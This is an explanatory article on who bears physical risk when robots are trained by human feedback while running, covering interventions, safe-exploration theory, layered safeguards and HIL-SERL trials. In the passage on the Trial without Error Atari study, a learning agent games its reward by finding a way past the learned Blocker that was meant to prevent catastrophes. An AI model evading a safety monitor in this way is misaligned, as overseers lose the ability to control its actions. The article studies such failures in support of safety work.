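# Who bears the risk while a physical machine is taught by human feedback

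## How a machine is taught while it runs, and who is within reach

Teaching a machine by human feedback means using information from people who watch it work to change the rule that controls it. These people show it the task, take over when it errs, correct a movement, or mark an attempt as a success or a failure. Engineers call the rule a policy, and it determines what the machine does in response to what it senses. Developers train robot arms, road vehicles and plant controllers this way, sometimes while the machines are already doing paid work. A mistaken movement can injure the person supervising, a colleague walking past or a stranger, and it can spoil goods or stop a production line. Much of the benefit of a better policy goes to the firm that trains it.

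### An hour at the packing line

*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a pair of industrial arms was taught to lay a metal chain in a box, close the lid and tuck in the flaps. An operator stood by with a virtual-reality controller during the training. The arms learned this task and three others, each in a session of less than an hour.

Before the session begins, people steer the robot's arms through the task by remote control, and the developer trains a first version of the policy on recordings of those runs. During the session, the policy takes in images from three cameras and the positions of the joints, and it produces the next 50 small movements, which take a little under two seconds. While the arms carry out one batch, a computer prepares the next.

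Then the chain snags on the edge of the box. The operator takes over, moves the arms in small steps from their current position, frees the chain and hands control back. At each handover the software deletes the movements still in the queue, because they were planned for an earlier situation. Such a takeover is called an intervention. It prevents damage to the box or injury to somebody's fingers, and it gives the policy an example of how to recover.

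The system stores every movement with a label that records whether a human or the policy produced it, not how good it was. When the box is finished, the operator confirms the result. The server adds only successful attempts to the training data and discards those that failed, timed out or ended in a stop. After every five saved attempts, the training computer publishes a new version of the policy, which the robot adopts before the next box.

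Gu and colleagues give full counts for one of their tasks, putting a screwdriver bit into a holder. The session produced 41 saved attempts and 21.6 minutes of recorded motion. The human controlled 3.69% of that motion, about 48 seconds, and the share fell as the session went on. This figure covers only saved attempts, so it doesn't include everything the operator had to catch. It also leaves out the time spent watching, which was most of the operator's job.

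Safety and training conflict slightly at this point. An operator who takes over at the first doubt protects the box but gives the policy little practice where it is weak. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that their policies improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore by trying actions whose results the policy had not yet learned.

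### What people supply, and where they stand to supply it

Takeovers are one of several kinds of human feedback. In a demonstration, a person performs the whole task and the policy learns to imitate it. A correction, unlike a demonstration, starts from something the machine has just done. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it as a change $\Delta\xi$ to a stretch of movement $\xi$ such that $\xi + \Delta\xi$ is better than $\xi$. People can also rate attempts by scoring them or choosing the better of two. The simplest feedback is a success label, which records only whether the task was completed, such as whether the box is packed.

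Demonstrations, corrections and ratings differ in the skill they need and in how close they bring a person to the robot. Someone demonstrating with a remote controller can keep a distance. One way to correct a robot is to push its arm into the right position, which means touching it. A person can give ratings from a video after the robot has stopped.

Success labels are the easiest feedback to supply for a large fleet, but using them in place of takeovers does not necessarily reduce people's exposure to the machines. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that shared one policy. After an early stage with demonstrations and takeovers, the operators gave only success labels and reset the scene after each attempt. The software took the last few seconds before each failure, searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trained more heavily on what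 the robots had done there. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. But somebody still had to reset the scene, which on a packing line usually means reaching into the space where the robot arms work.

### Why the developer wants the real machine

In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that real attempts use up time, equipment, energy and human effort, and that a failure may damage an object. Recordings and simulators avoid most of that. But recordings mostly show the task going well. When a policy trained on them makes a small error, the arm ends up in a position the recordings don't cover, and the policy makes more errors there.

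Let $d_h$ be the mix of situations that arise when a human does the task, and $d_\pi$ the mix that arises when the policy $\pi$ does it. Training on recordings reduces the average error over $d_h$, but the policy's average error on the packing line is taken over $d_\pi$, and the only way to sample $d_\pi$ is to let the policy run.

The teaching can happen in a simulator if the simulated physics are close enough to the real ones, which is hard to achieve for packing. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes about two weeks spent at a Siemens factory in Erlangen teaching a robot to put transparent accessory bags into boxes. The policy confused the edges of overlapping bags, and the hook on a network cable caught on the instruction manual. A simulator would have to reproduce such details to teach a policy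 to cope with them. The team recorded 2,535 episodes, about ten hours of data, but the final success rate fell short of what they had hoped for. They had collected examples of recovery by steering the robot into trouble by hand, and they suspected that these staged failures differed from the policy's own. They recommended letting a person take over from the running policy instead.

There is decent evidence that training on real machines while they run improves their performance. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 robots for four hours, gathering about 60 robot-hours of data. On four long tasks, one of them packing shoes, the average score rose from 0.79 after training on stored data to 0.91 after training on the running fleet. Two other methods given the same amount of time reached only 0.77 and 0.73, so the choice of method also mattered.

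None of this shows that the policy has to change during the session, which Gu and colleagues tested separately. In one arm, they kept the first version fixed while they collected data with takeovers, and trained only afterwards. The final policies were about equally good: the two methods tied on the screwdriver bit, and mid-session training had one more success in twenty on each of two towel tasks and two more on the chain. Differences that small could easily be chance. Mid-session training is clearly faster, because a better version is available before the operator goes home. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of policies that turn images and written instructions into movements, recommends one form of learning on the job, reinforcement learning, only where the robot can safely make many autonomous trials.

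### Training during the run and training between runs

Online training, in the strict sense, changes the policy while the machine is running. This happened in Gu and colleagues' session and in Wang and colleagues' fleet, where a central computer sent out a new policy every 50 training steps. In *SOP* (2026), robots stream their data to a cloud server and receive updated policies as they work. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has announced a pilot of reinforcement learning on an active manufacturing line with Longcheer Technology, according to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025).

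In the wider sense, online training also covers machines that collect data now and get a new policy later. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) gathered trials, success labels and corrections, retrained the policy away from the robot, and repeated the cycle. A factory used boxes their robot had assembled. The robot company Ultra does something similar in its customers' warehouses. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, published by Physical Intelligence (2026), which developed the underlying model, Ultra says that remote staff step in when the model has trouble with a real order, and that the resulting data improve the next version.

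The distinction matters for risk because a pause between versions leaves time for a test. Gao and colleagues treat validation as a step that any new version must pass before release. Gu and colleagues describe no such step, and their robot takes up each version at the next break between attempts. In the strict case, what an operator learned about the machine's behavior may be out of date twenty minutes later. When machines share a policy, a takeover in one building can also change how an arm moves in another, where nobody saw the original mistake.

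### The people around the machine

Four groups can lose something while a developer trains a policy: the supervisor, the workers nearby, the owner of the equipment and the public. It helps to ask whether each group is physically exposed, whether it pays, whether it can stop the machine and whether it benefits, because these are often different people.

The supervisor watches the machine and can intervene. At the packing line, the supervisor stands close enough to see the chain, and so perhaps close enough for an arm to reach. The supervisor has more power to stop the robot than anyone else on the floor and is paid a wage for this work, but does not normally get a share in the policy. Ultra's intervention staff work remotely, so an arm in a warehouse cannot hit them, but they do get tired, and Ultra lists reduced fatigue among the benefits of a better model. Because these staff are elsewhere,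 the people in the building may have no trained supervisor beside them.

Bystanders are people within reach of the machine who have no part in training it. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the US workplace safety agency's technical manual, mentions cleaners and warehouse staff whose duties take them past the guarding, and recommends training for them too. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports on learned controllers that ran on a live electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea, without physical fencing, in a space the robots shared with workers. The robots' safety pauses lowered output, which gives an owner a reason to want fewer pauses. A nearby worker can halt the robot by pressing an emergency stop, if one is within reach, or by setting off a sensor, but may not know that a training session is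 under way.

The owner, meaning the firm or household whose equipment it is, faces mostly financial risk. The most common loss is probably the work of repacking badly packed boxes. Among the failed attempts at the Siemens factory, 65% left some of the bag's contents on top of the product and 23% involved picking up several bags at once. Stoppages can be frequent without wasting much time. The 96-robot fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average but lost only 1.3% of its robot time to faults. Owners can refuse training altogether or confine it to a quiet shift, and they benefit directly when the robot packs better. Ownership may also be divided. Siemens tested the robot in its own factory, but Ultra's robots work on other firms' premises, so one company may bear the cost of a broken gripper and another the cost of a late order.

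Members of the public rarely come near a packing line, except as visitors or delivery drivers. They get much closer to a robot folding laundry in a home, one of Amin and colleagues' settings, and to a car being tested, such as the one that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. They usually can't stop the machine, aren't paid to be near it, and have no contract with the developer. If they benefit, they do so later, as customers.

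The developer, often working from another building, decides how often the policy changes and how freely it explores. Data collected at one site can also benefit people far from it. Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots, reported that adding its own data to the general training of Physical Intelligence's model cut missed grasps by 42% and interventions by half. Weave benefited along with the developer, but the developer can also use such data in a model that serves other customers, which the person who made the corrections generally cannot do.

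The table applies the four questions to the imaginary packing line. Its entries are reasoned starting positions, which contracts, insurance and law can change.

| Cost | Who is exposed | Who pays first | Who can stop or limit it | Who benefits from accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Supervisor; anyone cleaning, restocking or passing | The injured person, then the employer or its insurer | Supervisor; owner, through guards and stops | Owner (output); developer (data) |
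| Strain from watching and takeovers | Supervisor, on site or remote | Supervisor; later the employer, through absence | Whoever sets shifts and robots per person | Owner and developer, with fewer staff to pay |
| Breakage | Goods, grippers, arms | Whoever owns the broken item | Supervisor; owner, through force limits | Developer, if failures guide the next version |
| Downtime | Owner; workers further down the line | Owner; workers on piece rates | Owner, by choosing when training runs | Developer, who gets robot time |
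| Privacy | Everyone the cameras record | The people recorded | Owner and developer, through camera angles and deletion | Developer, who keeps the footage |
| Blame | Supervisor, as the last person in control | Supervisor, through discipline or prosecution | Whoever keeps the logs and investigates | Firms whose design choices escape scrutiny |

Blame and privacy both depend on the training record. A log that marks whether a human or the policy made each movement can show which had control when a robot arm struck someone, but not whether the human had a fair chance to prevent it.

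### The vocabulary of safeguards

Commissioning is the staged testing and acceptance of a machine on its site before normal use. OSHA expects the employer to ensure that acceptance tests take place before a robot application first starts up, and advises reviewing the written risk assessment if anything about the application changes. This process is hard to apply to a policy that changes every five boxes.

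In shadow mode, a policy runs on live data and the system records its outputs without carrying them out. A new packing policy could run this way for a week without moving anything, which is safe, but nobody would learn how the chain reacts to its movements. In advisory mode, the system shows the policy's recommendations to a person, who decides whether to carry them out.

An interlock is a protective function, separate from the policy, that stops or prevents motion when a required condition is not met. For example, if someone opens the gate to the robot's cell, the arms halt regardless of what the policy has just computed. An enabling device is a switch that a person must hold in position for the machine to move. The usual kind has three positions, and the robot stops if the worker lets go or clenches. Workers use it mainly in manual mode, at a low speed limit, when they must stand inside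 the cell to program the robot. The packing robot moves under its own policy between takeovers, so it gets those protections only if the owner decides to add them. Residual risk is the danger that remains after all the safeguards have acted.

OSHA bases its definitions on the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international robot safety standard. A 2025 edition has replaced it, according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

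### What the records leave out

Much of the evidence on who gets hurt is indirect because few public records show whether a machine was learning when it caused harm. Robot-learning papers mostly report success rates, speed and takeover rates. A procedure that saves only successful attempts, as Gu and colleagues' does, leaves out of its training data the failures an accident investigator would most want to see.

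Some of the evidence has to come from conventional robots. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many accidents happened outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance. Online training is similar in that people stand close to a machine whose next movement they cannot reliably predict. In one example from OSHA's manual, a robot made an unexpected movement during programming and struck a worker. One possible cause was that the worker did not know what motions to expect from the program. Someone could at least have looked up that program beforehand, but the packing-line operator has no equivalent document for a version of the policy that is ten minutes old.

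## What theory says about learning without serious accidents

An operator who can't predict how the newest version of a policy will behave would be better off with a guarantee that covered every version, including the bad early ones. Ordinary learning theory doesn't provide one, because its measures of performance give early mistakes little weight in the long run.

Theorists usually score a learner by its regret, which is the reward the best available policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. A method passes if regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so that regret per step shrinks toward zero. Suppose a robot makes about $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes in $T$ moves. After a million moves it has made about 1,000 mistakes, or one in every thousand moves. After 100 million moves the rate has fallen to one in ten thousand, but the total has risen to 10,000. The average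 is an adequate measure if the mistakes are as minor as a badly tucked flap, but not if some of them are crushed hands.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Some models assume the machine is reset after each attempt, and others assume that no action has permanent effects. Handing a packing robot a new box is a sort of reset, but it doesn't undo an injury to the operator's fingers.

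Without such an assumption, trial and error faces what *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A machine has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. The machine can get data on the bad action only by taking it, which causes the accident.

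A model that predicts consequences helps only if its predictions include the bad outcome. The simulated experiments in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) include a navigation task with a trap. Planners that considered several possible futures succeeded at least 96.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for planning with a single predicted future, which averaged out the trap. Stopping at the last moment does not always work, because an arm swinging a heavy part may already be past the point where braking helps. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) sets the stricter requirement that every intermediate policy stay safe indefinitely.

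### Asking for help

The 2024 paper's remedy is to let the machine ask a human mentor for help. At each step $t$ the machine sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, from a single vehicle crash to larger disasters. The product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, so small risks add up. A policy that is safe with probability 0.999999 at each step has only a 37% chance of lasting a million steps.

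Regret now compares the machine's chance of avoiding catastrophe with the mentor's, where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The aim is for the expected total, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the planned run gets longer, while the share of steps that need a query also approaches zero. The machine learns only from what the mentor does. It never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether an accident happened but not how likely it was.

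That would be useless if every situation were unlike every other, so the proof needs an assumption, local generalization. If the mentor showed an action in situation $x'$, that action must be nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar situation $x$:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here $L$ is a constant, and the right-hand side grows with the distance between the two situations. On the packing line, the movement that frees a chain from the edge of the box should be about as safe if the chain snags a centimeter further along.

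Even with this assumption, the first theorem shows that any method whose queries become rare has a worst case in which regret goes to 1, meaning the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the machine is almost certain to cause one. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently. A query in one section therefore carries no information about the others, and a machine that seldom asks has to guess in most of them.

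The positive theorem assumes a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The policy must belong to a known class with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns of behavior a class can produce. The inputs must also not be concentrated on a few awkward cases, though a stricter condition on the class removes this requirement. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor, which keeps mistakes few. It also asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor showed the proposed action, which keeps each mistake small.

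If $n$ numbers describe a situation, and the situations stay within a fixed range, the expected regret and the expected number of queries are at most on the order of

$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T\qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\log T.$$

So regret vanishes and queries become rare, but very slowly. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the system would query on 10% of a million steps when $n=1$ and on 72% when $n=10$. The packing robot takes in three camera images, which contain far more than ten numbers. These are worst-case bounds, and a real system might need far less help, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

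A machine can avoid catastrophe and still fail at its task, such as packing boxes. In their 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues also require the machine to earn reward, let its actions determine which situations come next, and never reset it. They split its shortfall against the mentor into a part due to worse actions and a part due to worse situations. The sum is at most $T+1$ times the catastrophe regret (in a version that adds payoffs instead of multiplying them). Since that regret shrinks with $T$, the average shortfall goes to zero. The query bound also improves, but with ten dimensions and a million steps it is still about half the steps. They state that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains an open problem, and assumes that the machine observes everything relevant.

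*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers a machine that has nobody to ask for help. It can either follow an existing policy or abstain for a safe reward of zero. Acting can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, a method that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from familiar ones, no method can guarantee good results, because the machine learns nothing from abstaining about what acting would have done. The approach also requires that doing nothing be safe, which is usually the case for a packing arm between boxes but not for a car in the fast lane.

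### Blocking by hand, then by classifier

An older and more practical idea is to have a person veto dangerous actions, then train a program to take over the vetoing. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. A human watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the learning program chose a catastrophic action, the human substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. A classifier, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

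Atari games pose no physical danger, so the team defined certain events as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Changing the action at the last moment could prevent any of them. Without oversight, the programs had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker overseeing them, they had none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

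An early Road Runner Blocker did much worse. The program could score extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the reward was still there, so training in effect searched for gaps in the Blocker. After 16 million frames the program found another way, which was to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the coyote. That position looked unlike the deaths in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate climbed almost to its unsupervised level. The team spent twenty minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

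Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them never brought the catastrophe rate to zero. The program would learn to avoid a catastrophic action, then forget and have to cause more catastrophes to relearn. Even after one program had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. These programs were not stable enough for a supervisor to relax after an hour of good behavior.

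The human time needed is the average time to judge a frame, multiplied by the number of frames per attempted catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong this was $0.8\text{ s}\times166\times120$, or about 4.4 hours. A program that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one only every 100,000 frames or so, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For the harder game Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year. They suggested, among other remedies, a program that seeks out catastrophes early to supply examples faster. This is harmless in a video game, but on a factory floor each extra example would be a near miss for whoever is standing there.

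Robotics researchers still use the idea. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned program decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. This program trains alongside the robot's policy, and a human can take over as a backstop.

### Limits that tighten when the policy is less reliable

Blocking makes accidents rarer. One can also accept that some will happen and limit how hard the robot can hit. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, did this with torque, the turning force in a robot's joints. Let $p_u$ be the fraction of time steps on which the robot breaks a safety condition, such as tilting a full cup too far, and let $\tau$ be the torque limit. They assume that damage occurs only when the robot breaks the condition, and that the worst possible damage is proportional to $\tau$. To keep expected damage below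 a chosen ceiling $D_{\text{safe}}$, they set

$$\tau=\frac{D_{\text{safe}}}{p_u'},$$

where $p_u'$ is a forecast for the next round of trials. It consists of the rate just measured, plus an allowance for what the policy update might change and another for what a new torque limit might change. With a ceiling of 0.5, as in most of their simulations, a forecast of 50% unsafe steps gives a limit of 1 newton-meter, and a forecast of 20% gives 2.5. When the team left out either allowance, the simulated robot exceeded the ceiling.

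They also tested the method on a PR2 research robot that had to swirl a cup of almonds. It spilled 7.8 almonds on average in 8.3 minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. But the method guarantees that the first round will stay under the ceiling only if the starting torque limit is below $D_{\text{safe}}$, because then even a policy that is always unsafe stays under it. The PR2 had so much friction that the team started at 1.8 newton-meters with a ceiling of 1.3. The first round could therefore stay under the ceiling only if the robot was unsafe less than about 72% of the time. It did stay under in all three runs, though the method hadn't guaranteed that.

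It is convenient to assume that damage is proportional to force, though Held and colleagues note that other relationships would work. For people the assumption is probably wrong, because a light knock can leave a hand with no lasting harm while a harder one can break a finger. Limiting the product of frequency and force also treats many light knocks as equal to one heavy blow. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), which covers a robot learning to assemble industrial connectors, lowers the permitted force along each axis as the measured contact force rises, which requires no forecast.

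More recent methods track uncertainty in their models of the robot. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious fallback policy and a limit on harm in each episode. Before each action, the software adds the harm so far to the harm it predicts if the fallback takes over after that action, plus an extra amount where its model of the robot is uncertain. If the total reaches the limit, the fallback acts instead. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) samples many plausible models of the robot and allows only policies that meet the safety constraint in all of them. As data arrive, the models converge and the constraint loosens. Both teams proved that the constraint holds with high probability throughout learning and tested their methods on real robots.

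Both proofs require a starting policy that is known to be safe, and Vignola and colleagues explain that without prior knowledge nobody can certify any policy as safe. The budgets also limit only expected harm, so if a designer scores a serious injury at 1,000 and sets the budget at 1, the constraint still permits an average of one serious injury per thousand episodes.

### What gets past two safeguards

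A real packing line would combine several of these protections, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on the way they combine. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the robot makes 2 hazardous moves an hour while it learns, the supervisor catches 95% of them, and an interlock stops 99% of the rest. Then

$$2\times0.05\times0.01=0.001$$

hazardous moves an hour reach someone, or one per 1,000 hours. That is two a year on a line that runs 2,000 hours. A fleet of 96 such robots would accumulate 1,000 robot-hours in less than eleven hours.

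The multiplication is correct if the interlock's 99% applies to moves that the supervisor has missed. Likewise, Plaut and colleagues can multiply their payoffs without assuming independence because each payoff is conditional on no earlier catastrophe. But the 99% may well come from an engineer testing the interlock by itself, against hazards of every kind. Using it here assumes that the hazards the supervisor misses are no harder for the interlock to catch than other hazards. They could be harder, for example if a stack of boxes hides a hand from both the supervisor and a sensor.

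Suppose both tests were accurate, so the supervisor misses 5% of hazardous moves and the interlock misses 1%. The share that gets past both could then be anywhere from zero, if they never miss the same move, to 1% (one move every 50 hours), if the supervisor misses every move the interlock misses.

| Situation | Supervisor misses | Interlock then fails | Reach someone per hour | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
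| Independent safeguards, alert supervisor | 5% | 1% | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |
| Tired supervisor | 20% | 1% | 0.004 | 250 hours |
| Partly shared failures | 5% | 10% | 0.01 | 100 hours |
| Every interlock failure coincides with a miss | 5% | 20% | 0.02 | 50 hours |
| No interlock | 5% | 100% | 0.1 | 10 hours |

If fatigue lowers a supervisor's catch rate from 95% in the first four hours of a shift to 80% in the last four, the average is one miss per 400 hours, and four-fifths of the risk falls in the second half of the shift. A single catch rate for the whole shift hides this difference. Experiments are needed to measure how much real supervisors decline.

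It is even harder to assume that safeguards fail independently when one of them is learned. A Blocker trained on a supervisor's decisions copies that supervisor's blind spots, so putting it behind the same supervisor adds less protection than you would expect from its test score. Its failure rate can also rise as the policy trains against it, as happened in Road Runner. A switch on the gate has neither problem, which is a good reason to keep at least one safeguard that doesn't depend on learning. The rate of 2 hazardous moves an hour won't stay fixed either, and could jump after an update.

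### Whose harm the bounds count

Each of these guarantees limits a single total, regardless of who bears the risk. The asking-for-help theorems use one probability of catastrophe per step, Held and colleagues use one damage ceiling, and Wendl and colleagues use one budget. In the calculation above, two hazardous moves a year reach someone. That total is the same whether they reach the supervisor, who had a way to stop the robot, or a cleaner who didn't know a training session was under way. The total also doesn't show who chose the ceiling, though in practice it is likely to be the developer or the owner.

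A separate limit on expected damage, $\mathbb{E}[d_i]\le D_i$, could apply to each person $i$ within reach, instead of one limit overall. This is easy to write down but hard to put into practice, because someone would have to know who is within reach and how often, and decide how much expected damage each person may be exposed to.

In this mathematics, the mentor follows a fixed policy, answers whenever the machine asks, and never tires or gets hurt. Regret measures only the gap between the machine's performance and the mentor's, so harm that the mentor's own policy would have caused doesn't count against the machine. Liaw and Plaut address the mentor's absence, because supervision can be costly or impractical at scale, but their solution removes the person from the model altogether. In the asking-for-help theorems, a query counts as one unit of attention. On a packing line, it may also require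 someone to stand beside the robot arm. A method that asks often could lower the chance of catastrophe per step while adding hours of exposure for the person it asks, and the theorems don't count those hours.

A separate branch of theory considers who bears the burden of exploration. Raghavan (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, treats exploration as a burden that a system's future users impose on its current ones. When the data are diverse enough and the system always takes the action that looks best, one group's presence does almost no harm to another. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) raises the concern that some subgroups of patients may bear more than their share of the bad results of exploration. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) divides the burden between groups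 using a bargaining rule from economics.

This work applies only partly to a packing line. Raghavan's model comes from search and content systems, where the burden on a user is a worse result, and the next one can be better. The bargaining approach assumes that the groups and the decision maker ultimately want the same thing. A cleaner who walks past a learning robot may never use it or benefit from what it learns, and takes no part in the bargaining.

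## Trials of robots taught by people in laboratories, factories and homes

In recent trials, people teaching robots have reset the scene between attempts, steered robot arms out of trouble and guided an arm by hand. The published results are precise about how often the robots succeeded but vague about the burden that training placed on the people around them.

Much of this work builds on HIL-SERL, a method that Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024. Newer methods beat it on difficult tasks, but many keep its basic design.

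### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

The operator first has to define success. They steer the arm through the task with a 3D mouse, a knob that slides and twists in every direction, and mark the camera images in which the task is complete. About 200 images of success and 1,000 other images are enough to train a classifier, a program that sorts new images into "done" and "not done". Collecting the images takes about five minutes, and the classifier usually reaches at least 95% accuracy. The operator then records 20 to 30 full demonstrations.

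From then on, two programs run at the same time. The actor runs the current policy on the robot and issues a movement command ten times a second. The learner trains the policy on the resulting data and periodically sends the actor a new version.

The system keeps two data buffers. One starts with the demonstrations, and the other collects everything the robot does during training. The system saves the operator's movements during a takeover in both buffers, and the policy's own movements only in the second. The learner draws half of each training batch from each buffer. Because the demonstration buffer is smaller, the learner reuses each human correction more often than an ordinary movement, so a few seconds of takeover can change the policy a lot.

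The learner's central estimate is $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. It adjusts this estimate toward

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is 1 if the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is the policy's next action. The policy then shifts toward actions with higher values. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.97 or 0.98 for most tasks. At 0.97, a success that comes one second later is worth only $0.97^{10}\approx0.74$ as much, so the policy learns to be fast.

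The reward contains almost nothing else, though some tasks add a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements. A gentle insertion and a rough one score the same if they take equally long, so the operator or the controller, the software that turns the policy's commands into motor torques, has to protect against rough contact.

HIL-SERL's controller runs 1,000 times a second and behaves like a spring that pulls the gripper toward the commanded position. If the policy commands a position on the far side of an obstacle, an ordinary spring would push very hard. HIL-SERL caps the distance between the actual and commanded positions at $\Delta$, which limits the force from the spring and its damping to

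$$k_p|\Delta|+2k_d|\Delta|f.$$

Here $k_p$ is the stiffness, $k_d$ the damping and $f$ the control frequency. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) ran HIL-SERL for comparison with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per meter, a damping of 89 newton-seconds per meter, and a cap of 7.5 millimeters in the least restricted direction. The first term then comes to 22.5 newtons, about the weight of 2.3 kilograms. But the second comes to 1,335 newtons, because it allows for the gripper crossing from one limit to the other in a thousandth of a second. No such arm can move that fast, so the formula greatly overstates the likely force and is too loose to reassure anyone standing nearby. When Johannsmeier and Narang drove the arm into a hard surface with this controller, the force peaked at 28.2 newtons.

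The cap did not apply to Luo and colleagues' two most violent tasks, flipping an object in a pan and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, in which the policy commanded forces directly. Operators also did not correct the whipping robot during training, because doing so would have been impractical.

Operators also have to limit their help, though one who doesn't yet trust the robot has good reason to take over for long stretches and finish the task. Luo and colleagues warn against doing this repeatedly, especially early on, because the learner then overestimates the value of the situations leading up to the success and training can become unstable.

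### What it achieved, and how often people reached in

Luo and colleagues trained policies for twelve tasks, including inserting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling parts of an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Every policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Policies that only imitated people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for the timing belt, which took 6 hours.

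Takeovers were essential for the harder tasks. When the team left them out and supplied ten times as many demonstrations, the success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on a car dashboard task.

The training times do not show how often a person had to reset the scene. The robot could do this itself for some tasks, but people did it for five of them, and the number of resets can be roughly estimated from the training records. The timing-belt policy trained on 108,000 steps, with at most 200 steps per attempt, so there were at least 540 attempts in six hours. The Jenga policy trained on 10,000 steps, with exactly 20 per attempt, so there were 500 attempts in 75 minutes, or one every nine seconds. After each attempt, a person judged the result and reset the scene. If the arm is within reach of that person during a reset, its behavior between attempts matters as much as its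 behavior during them, but Luo and colleagues do not describe what held it still.

The researchers also got close to the robots on purpose, to test whether the finished policies could recover from disruptions. They forced grippers open in the middle of a task and moved parts while the robot was trying to fit them. This is reasonable for people who built the robot and know its limits, but a factory worker who did the same to clear a jam would be taking a larger risk.

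### Other ways to take over

Johannsmeier and Narang, who work at NVIDIA, had operators correct the robot by hand instead of with a mouse. The operator holds down a button to pause the policy, then pushes the arm where it should go. The researchers tested this on four insertion tasks, including fitting a busbar, a metal part that carries power across a data-center tray. On that task, their cumulative measure of intervention fell from 9,286 with HIL-SERL to 2,920 with a better controller and the same mouse, and to 1,327 when they added hand guidance.

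The controller accounted for most of the reduction in interventions on all four tasks, and a better controller lets the operator keep a distance from the robot. Hand guidance cut the remaining interventions by another 34% to 64%, but each one then involved physical contact with the robot. All the results come from one practiced operator who knew which system was running, and the researchers repeated only the memory-card task.

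The researchers limited the arm's speed to 10 centimeters a second, or 5 for the memory card. They also measured the force when the arm pressed against a hard surface with instructions to stop once the force passed 10 newtons. It peaked at 22.5 newtons with their controller and 46.5 with a simpler one, partly because the system checked the stopping condition only ten times a second, and an arm moving at 10 centimeters a second travels a centimeter between checks. They state that they have no formal guarantee on the worst-case force.

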